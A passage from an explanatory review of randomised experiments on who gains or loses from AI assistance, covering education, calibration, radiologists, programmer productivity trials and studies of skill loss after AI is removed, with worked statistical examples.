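which gives c = 17 and d = −3. AI helps checkers and slightly harms the others, although both groups gain on average.

The main assumption, which Lan and colleagues call treatment-effect sufficiency, is that once we know someone's class, nothing else in their earlier behaviour predicts the effect. It would fail here if the checkers in the first group were also better at checking than those in the second. The number of classes must also be right, or each estimate will be a blend of the true effects.

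The method also needs far more people than an ordinary comparison between groups. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and each group contains 100 people, the effect in each group has a standard error of 4 points. The difference between c and d then has a standard error of √(4² + 4²) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 11 points. The estimated difference of 20 points would have a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 42, so a trial of 200 people could not rule out that AI affects both classes equally.

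## Which users gained and which lost

In some studies, weaker performers gained more from AI than stronger performers, which narrowed the gap between them. In others, stronger performers gained more, and the gap widened.

### How AI could narrow or widen a gap

AI can narrow the gap between weaker and stronger performers by supplying a skill the weaker ones lack. For example, a poor writer can submit a chatbot's well-written answer, while a good writer would have written well anyway. Cruces and colleagues review several studies consistent with this explanation. In a trial with 758 consultants, the half who had performed worse beforehand improved by about 43%, compared with 17% for the other half. After a company gave an AI assistant to 5,172 customer-support agents, novices and less skilled agents resolved 30% to 34% more issues per hour, while the most experienced agents changed little.

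AI can widen a gap if using it well takes skill. A knowledgeable person may ask better questions, notice wrong answers and choose suggestions that suit the situation, as the stronger owners in the Kenyan business trial seem to have done. Cruces and colleagues also cite a university debating competition in which better debaters gained more from AI, and an analysis of more than 160,000 programmers in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones.

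A simple model can produce either pattern. Suppose a person scores s without AI, and that a share w of their work comes from the AI when they have it. Suppose also that the AI's part of the work would score m + ks, where k is how much each extra point of the person's own skill improves what they get from the AI. Then

gain from AI = w × (m + ks − s) = w × [m − (1 − k)s].

If k is less than 1, the gain falls as skill rises, and the gap narrows. If k is more than 1, the gap widens. The table shows both cases for two people who leave half their work to the AI.

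| | Weaker person | Stronger person | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| With AI, if its part is equally good for everyone (m = 80, k = 0) | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| With AI, if its part depends heavily on the user (m = −25, k = 1.5) | 37.5 | 75 | 37.5 |

In the last row, the weaker person gets work worth only 35 points from the AI and would have done better without it.

### Education and a business problem

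Most studies of AI at work compare people in the same job, who tend to have similar levels of education. Cruces and colleagues designed their experiment in Argentina to compare people aged 25 to 45 whose education differed more. Under the preregistered definition, the less educated group had finished high school but had completed less than half of a further degree.

Participants read several sources of information and an email from an imaginary boss, then wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. The AI group had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the same page as the task. Participants could earn up to about $18, depending on how they ranked among people with the same level of education and the same access to AI. This gave both education groups a similar reason to try hard.

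The scores below are in standard deviations, and the average for less educated people without AI is set at zero.

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| More educated | 0.55 | 1.38 | 0.83 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.14 | |

Less educated users and more educated users both gained a lot from AI, but the less educated gained about 50% more. With AI, the less educated did much better than the more educated did without it.

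In the model above, the gap with AI is 1 − w(1 − k) times the gap without it. Here the gap fell to about a quarter, so w(1 − k) is about 0.75. If the AI's part was equally good for both groups, the AI supplied about three quarters of the work. If more educated people got better work from it, it supplied a larger share. The chat logs suggest that more educated people did get somewhat more from the AI, because they wrote more detailed prompts and organised the work better. This may be why a gap remained.

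The experiment gives strong evidence that AI helped less educated people more on this task. It does not show that education was the reason, because the groups may have differed in other ways, such as experience of office work. The task also needed no specialist knowledge and came with all the necessary information, so it was easy to hand over to a chatbot.

### Self-study with ChatGPT

Anand and Idan (2026) found in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* that conventional measures of academic ability did not predict who gained. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineers, to teach themselves how large language models work. The students had to study for at least three hours a day for three days. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except language models, including textbooks, videos and other people. An exam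 measured what the students had learned rather than how well they worked with AI.

The ChatGPT group scored 56% on average and the other group 48%. Neither grades (p = 0.59) nor scores on a test taken before the study (p = 0.2) significantly predicted the gain, but "AI interaction competence", the ability to write good prompts and to filter and check the answers, did (p < 0.05). Students who knew little about the subject gained more than other students if they had high competence, but much less if they did not.

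Anand and Idan conclude that AI flattened the traditional differences between students and created a new one. Their evidence is too weak to show the flattening. Twenty-nine people dropped out, which would leave about 150. With that many people and such widely spread scores, the difference in gain between the stronger and weaker halves would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, as large as the average gain. The experiment could easily have missed a substantial difference in either direction.

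The result for competence depends on how the researchers measured it, which the paper describes inconsistently. It lists competence among the things students rated themselves on before randomisation, but later says that students did not rate their own competence and that the researchers inferred it from behaviour. If that behaviour came from the study period, access to ChatGPT may have affected it, and the measure would not be a moderator. Even if the measure came from before the trial, students with high competence may simply have been more motivated.

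Dropout also complicates the comparison, because twenty people left the group without language models and nine left the ChatGPT group. The direction of the resulting bias depends on who left. Anand and Idan say that it favoured ChatGPT, but if weaker students gave up when they could not use ChatGPT, those who remained were stronger than average, and the comparison understates ChatGPT's benefit.

A smaller comparison gives better evidence that skill matters. Anand and Idan randomly gave some of the novices in the ChatGPT group a list of topics to study, in a recommended order. These novices scored 45%, compared with 38% for novices who used ChatGPT without the list, and their scores varied less (a standard deviation of 14 points instead of 22). Students with low competence seemed to benefit most from the list. Another group of novices required to study for an extra hour each day did no better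 than the rest. This pattern is consistent with the idea that weak users get less from a chatbot because they don't know what to ask. But neither the list's overall benefit nor its larger benefit for less competent students was significant at the 5% level.

### Ability and calibration

*The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) measured ability at the task and calibration separately and found that they affect gains in opposite directions. Calibration is how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. For example, a well-calibrated person who feels 75% sure is right 75% of the time.

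The researchers showed 732 participants 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person pictured was over 21. They randomly assigned 493 participants to see an AI's estimate for half the photographs, and the other 239 never saw one. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone. Participants knew only that it was better than the average person and worse than the best.

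An answer counts as right if the stated probability is on the correct side of 50%. Confidence is the stated probability or 100% minus it, whichever is larger, so someone who answers 20% is 80% confident that the person is under 21. The two skills are then

ability = share of answers that are right

calibration = −|average confidence − ability|.

A perfectly calibrated person has a calibration score of zero, and someone who is right 65% of the time but 76% confident on average scores −11 points. About 80% of participants were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded average accuracy by 10.6 points.

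AI raised accuracy by an average of 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. Caplin and colleagues used a regression with interactions to estimate how this gain depends on ability and calibration, holding the other skill constant. People one standard deviation higher in ability gained 2.2 points less, and those one standard deviation higher in calibration gained 1.4 points more. Both results were statistically significant. The table shows the estimated gains for people one standard deviation above or below the average on each skill.

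| | Poorly calibrated | Well calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 7.0 points | 9.7 points |
| High ability | 2.7 points | 5.4 points |

In the same experiment, AI narrowed the gap between people of low and high ability but helped well-calibrated people more than others of equal ability.

People with higher ability also tend to be better calibrated. When the researchers left calibration out of the regression, the coefficient on ability shrank from −2.16 to −1.57, because poor calibration held back many of the low-ability people who had the most to gain. The change implies a correlation of about (2.16 − 1.57) ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.44 between the two skills. A study that measures only ability will therefore mix their effects.

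Caplin and colleagues measured both skills on photographs judged without AI and measured the gains on other photographs, so regression to the mean cannot have produced these results. A smaller weakness is that people in the AI group judged three quarters of their no-AI photographs after they had seen AI estimates, which may have changed how confident they felt.

The predicted gap between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles was 5.8 points without AI and 3.9 points with it. The researchers calculated that the gap with AI would be 2.3 points if everyone were perfectly calibrated. This assumes that calibration itself causes the larger gains, which is plausible, but the researchers did not randomise calibration, and well-calibrated people may differ in other ways, such as how much attention they pay. Adjusting for scores on a reasoning test did not change the result. Even short courses can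 improve calibration, so researchers could test the assumption by randomly assigning some people to take one before they work with AI.

### Two people who differ only in calibration

Suppose two people are equally good at judging ages. Working alone, each is right 55% of the time on half the photographs and 75% on the other half, or 65% overall. One is well calibrated. The other is 11 points too confident, about average for the experiment, and so feels 66% sure on the first half and 86% sure on the second.

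The AI is 60% accurate on some photographs and 80% accurate on the others, and it reports the correct figure for each photograph. The four combinations in the table are equally common, and the AI's errors are unrelated to the people's. On each photograph, both people follow the AI if it is more confident than they are, and otherwise use their own judgement.

| Person's accuracy alone | AI's accuracy | Calibrated person's choice and accuracy | Overconfident person's choice and accuracy |
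|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 60% | AI, 60% | Own judgement, 55% |
| 55% | 80% | AI, 80% | AI, 80% |
| 75% | 60% | Own judgement, 75% | Own judgement, 75% |
| 75% | 80% | AI, 80% | Own judgement, 75% |
| Average: 65% | 70% | 73.75% | 71.25% |

The calibrated person gains 8.75 points from AI and the overconfident person gains 6.25. The whole difference comes from the first and last rows, where the overconfident person overrules an AI that is more likely to be right.

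Too little confidence also reduces the gain from AI assistance. A third person with the same ability who always deferred to the AI would score 70% and gain only 5 points, because they would abandon their own judgement even where it was better. Consistent with this, Caplin and colleagues found that more confident people did relatively worse on photographs that the AI got right, and less confident people did relatively worse on those it got wrong.

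### Radiologists

A 2024 study of 140 radiologists found that the effect of AI varied between them, but neither experience nor skill predicted it well. The radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings, such as pneumonia, on chest X-rays, with and without seeing an AI's estimates. Most read 60 cases, half with AI and half without. The other 33 read every case both ways.

The researchers measured the effect of AI on each radiologist as the average error without AI minus the average error with it. Error is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The effects ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.4, while average errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14. After partial pooling to allow for noise, the half of radiologists with the higher effects still gained 0.47 points on average, and the other half lost 0.36.

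The researchers tried to predict the effects from years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools. Radiologists with a higher predicted benefit gained 0.07 points, and those with a lower predicted benefit gained 0.09. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a weak relationship is possible. But these traits explained little of the 0.83-point gap between the two halves.

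Regression to the mean largely explains why skill at the task seemed at first to be a much better predictor of gains from AI. When the researchers calculated unaided error and the effect of AI from the same cases, less accurate radiologists appeared to gain about 0.3 points more for every extra point of error, a highly significant result. The relationship was no longer significant when they used separate cases for the two calculations.

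The AI's errors mattered more. Radiologists' errors fell by 0.7 points when the AI's probability was within 20 points of the correct one, but rose by 17 points when it was off by more than 80. Such large mistakes were very rare, and they were not randomly assigned, so those cases may have been unusual in other ways too. The AI also gave only probabilities, without explanations, so these effects may differ in size with current tools.

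### Experienced programmers at METR

The METR trial from early 2025 shows that skilled people can lose from AI too. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 programmers working on 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

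The programmers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Specialists in economics had forecast a reduction of 39%, and specialists in machine learning 38%. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, said in an interview for Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study could not fully explain why the programmers' impressions were so wrong.

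*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap between felt and measured speed on short tasks such as simple arithmetic and naming Olympic medallists. People expected AI to save 56 seconds on average, but others randomly assigned to use it saved only about 7 seconds, a saving that could be due to chance. On the easier tasks, AI made people 10 seconds slower. Those making the predictions estimated fairly well how long they would take alone, but they greatly underestimated the time it takes to write a prompt and read the answer. In another experiment, experience with AI did not correct the mistake. People who had just used it were more likely to choose it again and more convinced that it was faster.

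Surveys are weak evidence about who gains. The Japanese technology site ITmedia (2026) describes a survey in which 62% of programmers with at least 16 years' experience said that AI tools had reduced their time on repetitive work, compared with 42% of those with two years or less. The survey did not measure time, and experienced programmers may also do different work, so the difference may not mean that AI is widening the gap between the two groups. In a METR survey, 349 technical workers put the value of their work with AI at a median of 1.4 to 2 times its value without it, but METR treats this result with some scepticism.

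In METR's second study, the 47 new participants took an estimated 4% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more. The ten returning programmers took an estimated 18% less, but the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The results are hard to interpret because many programmers were unwilling to work without AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept tasks without AI. Some participants also worked on something else while AI agents ran, which made it difficult to record how long each task took.

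A study can greatly underestimate the time AI saves if participants leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose AI would halve the time needed for 30% of a programmer's work and save 10% on the rest. If the programmer keeps the first kind of task out of the study, the measured saving is 10% instead of 22% (0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10%). Refusals to take part can also distort comparisons between users. If the people most skilled at using AI refuse, the study will underestimate the advantage of that skill.

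One solution is to give everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants used either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. They all had eight hours to make the same model fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-times speed-up. Nobody has to give up AI in this design, so fewer people should refuse to take part. However, it measures the benefit of a newer model over an older one, so it cannot show how either group would have done without AI.

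### What was random and what was not

Researchers randomised some form of AI assistance in all four experiments below, but not the traits they used to compare people.

| Experiment | Assigned at random | Only measured | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business problem | Access to AI | Education | Less educated people |
| Self-study | Access to ChatGPT; list of topics for some novices | Grades, prior knowledge, AI competence | People with high AI competence |
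| Ages from photographs | Access to AI | Ability, calibration | Less able people; better-calibrated people |
| Chest X-rays | Which cases came with AI | Experience, skill | No clear pattern |

These experiments can show that AI helps one group more than another, but not that changing a trait, for example by teaching people to write prompts, would change how much they gain. The list of topics in the self-study experiment comes closest to showing such an effect, because the researchers assigned it at random.

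Studies disagree about which programmers gain more from AI, perhaps partly because only some of the studies were experiments. Cruces and colleagues cite three field experiments with 4,867 programmers, in which AI increased the number of completed tasks by 26% on average and helped less experienced programmers more. An analysis of 160,000 programmers found that experienced programmers gained more, but it was not an experiment, so they may have differed from less experienced programmers in when and how they chose to use AI.

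### Explanations for the disagreement

**Ceiling effects** limit gains for strong performers who already score near the maximum, but they cannot explain why some people lose. They do not seem to be the main reason for the narrowing in Argentina, because scores with AI remained spread out instead of bunching near the maximum. They also cannot be the main explanation for the photograph results, where average accuracy with AI was only about 72%. The AI's own accuracy probably limited gains there, since people who were nearly as good as the AI had less to learn from it.

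AI seems more likely to help weaker people on tasks that come with all the information they need. Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, contrasts METR's trial, in which AI slowed programmers down, with a trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. In the Copilot trial, everyone built the same simple web server. People with AI were 56% faster, and less experienced programmers gained more. Lobentanzer attributes the difference between the trials to task complexity. That is probably part of the reason, but the trials also recruited very different people, and METR's programmers already knew their projects well.

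AI can also change which tasks people attempt. METR distinguishes between uplift on the tasks people did before, uplift on the tasks they do now, and uplift in the value of their work. A trial restricted to old tasks would not measure the gain to a weak programmer who uses AI to build something they couldn't build before.

A more accurate AI can make both ability and calibration matter less. If the AI in the worked example were 95% accurate on every photograph and reported that accuracy, the calibrated person and the overconfident person would both follow it and score 95%. However, Cruces and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which inequality can rise or fall as AI improves, depending on which tasks the AI can do and whether the same workers are good at all of them.

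Skill can be measured by education, grades, years of experience, accuracy at the task or skill with AI, and a person can be strong in one and weak in another. The photograph experiment shows that the choice of measure matters even when the people, the task and the AI are the same. A finding that skilled people gain more may therefore be compatible with a finding that they gain less.

Weak performers can catch up by copying the AI's answer if it is usable as it is. If they have to choose between good and bad suggestions, their own judgement still limits the result. In Argentina, participants who got a lot of help from the AI did well even when they put little time and effort into the task. The Kenyan owners had to decide which suggestions suited their businesses, and the weaker half did worse with the AI's help.

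This explanation fits those two trials well, but less able people still gained more in the photograph experiment, where everyone had to decide how far to trust the AI. The trials also differed in task, participants and model, as well as in how much judgement they required. To isolate the effect of judgement, researchers could measure everyone's skill beforehand, give all participants the same problem, and randomly vary what the AI shows them. Some would get a single correct answer, and others the same answer mixed with several plausible but wrong ones. If the need for judgement widens gaps, more skilled people should have a larger advantage in the second group.

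## Testing people after the AI is taken away

Most uplift studies score the work people do while they have AI. That is the right measure for people who will always have it. But a chatbot can give users an answer without teaching them how to reach it, and people who let it do the work get less practice. A study that scores only assisted work can therefore show a gain even when using AI makes the same people worse at doing the task alone. This matters most in education and in jobs where people have to check what the AI produces.

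### Assisted and unaided effects

An experiment needs three stages to detect this. Everyone first takes a baseline test without AI. The researchers then randomly assign people to work or study with or without AI for a while. Finally, everyone takes another test without AI. The assisted effect is the difference between the two groups' average scores during the second stage, and the unaided effect is the difference on the final test. In the invented example below, both groups averaged 50 at baseline.

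| | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second stage, when only the AI group has AI | 80 | 60 | +20 (assisted effect) |
| Final test, when nobody has AI | 55 | 65 | −10 (unaided effect) |

The AI group's average falls by 25 points between the second stage and the final test, but most of this fall comes from losing the AI's help, so it does not measure the unaided effect. The AI group still scores five points higher than at baseline, so it has not become worse at the task, but the control group scores 15 points higher. A negative unaided effect can mean that people lost a skill or that they learned less than they otherwise would have, and researchers need a baseline test of similar difficulty to tell which.

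*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial with about 1,000 high-school students. Those who had unrestricted access to GPT-4 while practising mathematics did 48% better than the control group during practice, but 17% worse in a later exam without it.

The content of the final test also matters. After participants in Argentina had worked on the business problem, Cruces and colleagues took the AI away and asked everyone to explain the problem's root cause, interpret a figure and recall a fact. These questions measure how much people took in about that problem. Measuring whether they had become better or worse at solving business problems would require giving them a new problem.

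### The persistence trials

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Two used fractions and the third used reading comprehension. Each took about 13 to 15 minutes. The AI group worked through 5 to 12 problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the control group did the same problems without it. The researchers then removed the AI, and everyone attempted three more problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

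AI improved performance on the practice problems in all three experiments. This is unsurprising for fractions, because the researchers had given the AI each solution in advance, so participants only had to type "answer?" to get it. The next table shows the results on the three final problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
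|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment (p = 0.24).

The first experiment probably exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group who could not do fractions could reach three by copying the AI's answers. This rule and the attention checks removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group. If none of the people removed could have solved any of the final problems, the full groups would have had almost the same success rate, about 55%.

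The researchers noticed this flaw and ran the second experiment to fix it. They gave everyone a short pre-test and used it to decide whom to exclude, which removed 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The loss was then about six percentage points instead of 17, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 12. This is much better evidence that AI harmed unaided performance, but the harm may be small.

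Some of the control group's advantage may also be specific to the test. One of the three final fraction problems was identical to a practice problem. People in the control group had already worked on that problem themselves, while many in the AI group had probably copied the answer, so the control group may have remembered it better.

Giving up explains at most about half of the loss in each experiment, even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped. The rest comes from wrong answers. People may also be less likely to give up when something depends on the result.

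At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. The last column compares each group's success rate on the final problems with its pre-test rate.

| Use of the AI | Share of AI group | Solved | Skipped | Change from pre-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
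| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
| Control group | – | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

The loss seems to fall entirely on people who asked the AI for answers. But people chose how to use the AI rather than being randomly assigned, and Liu and colleagues warn that the link may not be causal. There is good reason to take this warning seriously, because people who never used the AI worked alone, like the control group, but solved 12 percentage points more of the final problems. They were probably more able or more motivated from the start, even though the three easy pre-test problems did not show a difference. If the strongest people tended to ignore the AI, those who asked it for answers would look worse than the control group even if the answers did them no harm. Researchers could settle the question by randomly giving some people an assistant that provides only hints.

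### Two logic-puzzle experiments

Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, ran two separate experiments on whether the amount of AI use matters, using the same kind of puzzle in both. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, recruited 160 people and analysed data from 132. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, recruited 150 and analysed data from 124.

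In each puzzle, people had to use clues to put six objects in the right order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to a simulated AI, then alone again. On request, the AI revealed the correct position of one or more objects, in return for a small deduction from the person's score. It gave no explanations. Everyone saw the solution after each puzzle, and most people improved during the session.

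In the first experiment, Wu and colleagues divided people by how often they asked for help. Heavy users asked on more than 40% of puzzles. The researchers matched each of the 24 heavy users with someone who never used the AI and had been about as fast and accurate in the first stage, and did the same for 36 light users. The table shows the results in the last stage, when nobody had AI.

| | Objects placed correctly (of 6) | Objects placed correctly by matched non-users |
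|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 4.15 | 4.99 |
| Light users | 4.95 | 4.61 |

Heavy users also took longer than their matches, averaging 116 seconds per puzzle compared with 78. Light users were about as fast as their matches and more accurate, though the difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

Matching is weaker evidence than random assignment because it makes people alike only in what the researchers measured. Heavy users may have been more tired or less interested, in which case they would have improved less even without AI. The eight minutes of puzzles used for matching are also a noisy measure of ability. Suppose heavy users have an average ability of 40 and non-users 60, and that 60% of the variation in each group's scores reflects lasting differences. A heavy user and a non-user who both score 50 look well matched, but the heavy user was probably lucky and the non-user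 unlucky. On the next test, we should expect the heavy user to score about 46 and the non-user about 54, even if the AI had no effect on either.

The experiment randomised how informative the AI was. Each request revealed three positions for one group and only one for another, while a third group had no AI. People with the more informative AI did somewhat better while they had it (p < 0.10) and about as well as the control group afterwards. People with the less informative AI gained nothing while they had it and did worse afterwards (p = 0.08). Wu and colleagues suggest that weak hints interrupted people's thinking without making the puzzles much easier. This is possible, but neither p-value is below 0.05. People with the less informative AI also asked for help on only 22% of puzzles on average, so the hints probably didn't greatly affect what they learned.

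Wu and colleagues also conclude that the more informative AI widened the gap between initially strong and initially weak people. In the last stage, the gap was 2.56 correct objects per minute with this AI (p < 0.01) and 1.46 without AI (p = 0.06). But these p-values come from separate tests of each gap, not from a test of whether the gaps differ. The second p-value implies a standard error of nearly 0.8, so the difference of 1.1 between the gaps would not be significant even if the first gap had no sampling error.

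In the second experiment, Wu and colleagues randomly assigned people to lose 0.1 points per AI request, lose 0.18 points per request, or have no AI. The 0.1-point group averaged 6.7 requests and the 0.18-point group 3.3, although this difference could be due to chance. In the last stage, the 0.1-point group was as accurate as the others but slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for people who had never had AI (p = 0.01). This is the best evidence in either paper that access to AI reduced learning, because the comparison does not depend on who chose to ask for help.

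The second experiment also shows that assisted scores can mislead. The researchers used people's performance in the middle stage to predict their performance in the last stage. On average, the predictions were 0.22 correct objects per minute too high for people who had used the AI and 0.15 too low for people who had not. An employer who judged both groups by their middle-stage work would overestimate what the AI users could do alone.

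Wu and colleagues then asked whether the number of requests or the time spent thinking alone better predicted improvement. People who spent a larger share of their time working before asking for help improved more, with a coefficient of 0.125 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.246). The coefficient for the number of requests was almost exactly zero, but its interval ran from −0.122 to 0.124, so the two coefficients may not differ. Wu and colleagues call the link with independent work an association, since people chose how long to think before asking.

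### Medical trainees who learned from AI

Working with AI can also improve how well people later work without it. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*, taught medical trainees at a large Chinese hospital to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. In their first study, 336 trainees attended a lecture and then a 25-minute video workshop on ten real cases. For half the trainees, the workshop also showed an AI system's outline of each suspicious nodule, some measurements and an estimated probability of cancer. Everyone then judged 30 new scans, and a random half of each group had the AI's help.

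| Average accuracy | No AI while judging scans | AI while judging scans |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in training | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| AI in training | 71.0% | 81.3% |

Trainees who had AI only in the workshop were more accurate when tested without it than those who had never had it, by 3.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 6.3). The improvement came mainly from fewer false alarms. The share of cancers they detected was 4.1 points lower, although that difference could be due to chance. Because a missed cancer is usually worse than a false alarm, the gain in accuracy may overstate the benefit to patients.

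In this study, the trainees watched an instructor go through AI-annotated cases rather than using AI in their own work. The second study is closer to the persistence trials. One group had AI for the first 15 scans and lost it for the next 15. On those later scans, they were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had AI, a difference of 9.9 points (confidence interval 6.0 to 13.8).

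The opposite results for fractions and CT scans may come from how people used the AI's output. Somebody can copy the answer to a fraction problem without reading the problem. The trainees had the scan in front of them and had to make their own diagnosis. They seem to have thought about it, since they rejected the AI's advice on 76% of the scans it got wrong and only 14% of those it got right. The trainees also had a reason to try, according to He and colleagues, because the top 3% won a prize.

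Feedback may be another reason. In the fraction experiments, people without AI saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, so they could learn from their errors. The trainees without AI apparently got no feedback on whether their diagnoses were right, so the AI gave the other group information they could not get elsewhere. These explanations remain untested because no experiment has varied these features within one task. But the school mathematics trial offers some support for the first explanation, since a version of the AI designed as a tutor partly reduced the harm.

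### An exam after studying with GPT

The course study by Yi and colleagues suggests that the effect on unaided performance may also differ between people who have the same AI. In an exam taken without GPT, students who had used it actively, for example by trying problems first, did better than the control group, while those who had mostly adopted its answers showed little benefit (see the section on latent classes). The exam consisted of new problems in either game theory or Python.

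Of the 212 students with access to the AI, 75 mostly adopted its answers and another 38 did the assignment without using it. Those 38 scored about the same as the control group.

Students from higher-ranked universities and those with more prior knowledge were more likely to use GPT actively. Controlling for active use weakened the link between students' backgrounds and their exam scores by 14% to 32%. Stronger students seemed to gain more from access to GPT in both courses, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

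How a student's use is categorized depends partly on how many errors the AI makes. In game theory, 24 students counted as active because they corrected the AI's errors. Nobody corrected errors in Python, where GPT-4o made almost none. Students also chose how to use GPT. Researchers could test whether that choice matters by randomly requiring some students to attempt each problem before they see the AI's answer.

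### Effects that change with exposure

Most of these experiments tested people within an hour or two of their first use of the AI, and people may behave differently after months. Evidence over longer periods is harder to interpret. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of doctors at several colonoscopy centres, who found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have lost skill, but other things may also have changed. A randomised trial with repeated tests would be more convincing. The registration for *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* describes one in which junior and expert lawyers draft and critique patents with and without AI, then repeat the tasks three months later.

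*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) sets out which effects such trials should estimate. At any session, a person may or may not have AI, and may or may not have had it before. The invented scores below continue the example from the start of this section.

| AI in earlier sessions | AI in this session | Average score |
|---|---|---|
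| No | No | 65 |
| No | Yes | 82 |
| Yes | Yes | 80 |
| Yes | No | 55 |

They define four effects:

- The immediate effect is the effect of using AI for the first time, here 82 − 65 = +17.
- The habituation effect is the difference between having had AI all along and using it for the first time, here 80 − 82 = −2.
- The global effect is the effect of having AI throughout compared with never having it, here 80 − 65 = +15.
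- The skilling effect is the effect of past AI use on people who no longer have it, here 55 − 65 = −10.

The global effect is the assisted effect at this session, and it is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. The signs of these three effects can combine in six ways. The skilling effect is the unaided effect.

| Immediate | Habituation | Global | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
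| + | + | + | AI helps at once, and helps more as people get used to it |
| + | − | + | The benefit has shrunk but not disappeared |
| + | − | − | An early benefit has turned into harm, which a short trial would miss |
| − | + | + | People need practice before AI helps, so a short trial would wrongly reject it |
| − | + | − | The harm has shrunk, but people would still do better without AI |
| − | − | − | AI harms people at once, and the harm has grown |

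If AI harms people at first but helps later, Wang and Baiocchi recommend training people before they use it for real decisions. If the benefit shrinks, they suggest refresher training, or offering AI only for the decisions where it helps most. Researchers cannot tell from the signs alone why a benefit shrinks. People may have begun to accept wrong answers, ignore right ones, or lose the skill they need to tell them apart.

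The skilling effect can be positive or negative in any of the six cases. If the global effect is positive and the skilling effect is negative, as in the example, people do better only while they have the AI. If the signs are reversed, people do worse with the AI but learn something from using it. Wang and Baiocchi read a negative skilling effect as a sign of "deskilling", though it may also mean that people learned less than they would have without AI.

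The first cancer-diagnosis study has all four groups, if the workshop counts as an earlier session. The immediate effect is then 7.7 points, the habituation effect 5.8, the global effect 13.5 and the skilling effect 3.2. All four are positive, so the trainees benefited from AI both while they had it and afterwards.

Few trials can separate these effects. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour over time. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in a re-analysis of 74 studies of people working with AI. Participants typically did about 30 tasks in one session, with no practice. They were told whether their answers were right in only ten of the studies, and only three of those examined how people's use of AI changed.

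A common design, which randomises AI access separately for each task, can give misleading results when past use affects later performance. In the example, people who have used AI all along score 80 with it and 55 when they lose it. Comparing those two scores suggests that AI adds 25 points, but people who never had it score 65, so the true benefit is 15. The other 10 points arise because using AI has made people worse at working without it.

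Wang and Baiocchi propose a design called a stepped double wedge. Some people always have AI and some never do. The rest switch at a randomly chosen session, with some gaining AI and others losing it. At each session after the first, researchers can compare people with all four kinds of history. The formal method assumes that the AI stays the same and gives a single recommendation for each decision. Chatbots do not meet these assumptions, but comparing the four groups still makes sense for them.

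The design needs a lot of people. Five sessions give ten possible schedules, so a trial of 200 people would have 20 on each if the groups were equal. In the last session, the estimate of the skilling effect would compare 20 people who had just lost AI with 20 who had never had it, and its 95% confidence interval would be about ±0.6 standard deviations. Researchers who only need the effects at the end could instead use four groups of 50, one for each row of the table of scores, which would narrow the interval to about ±0.4.
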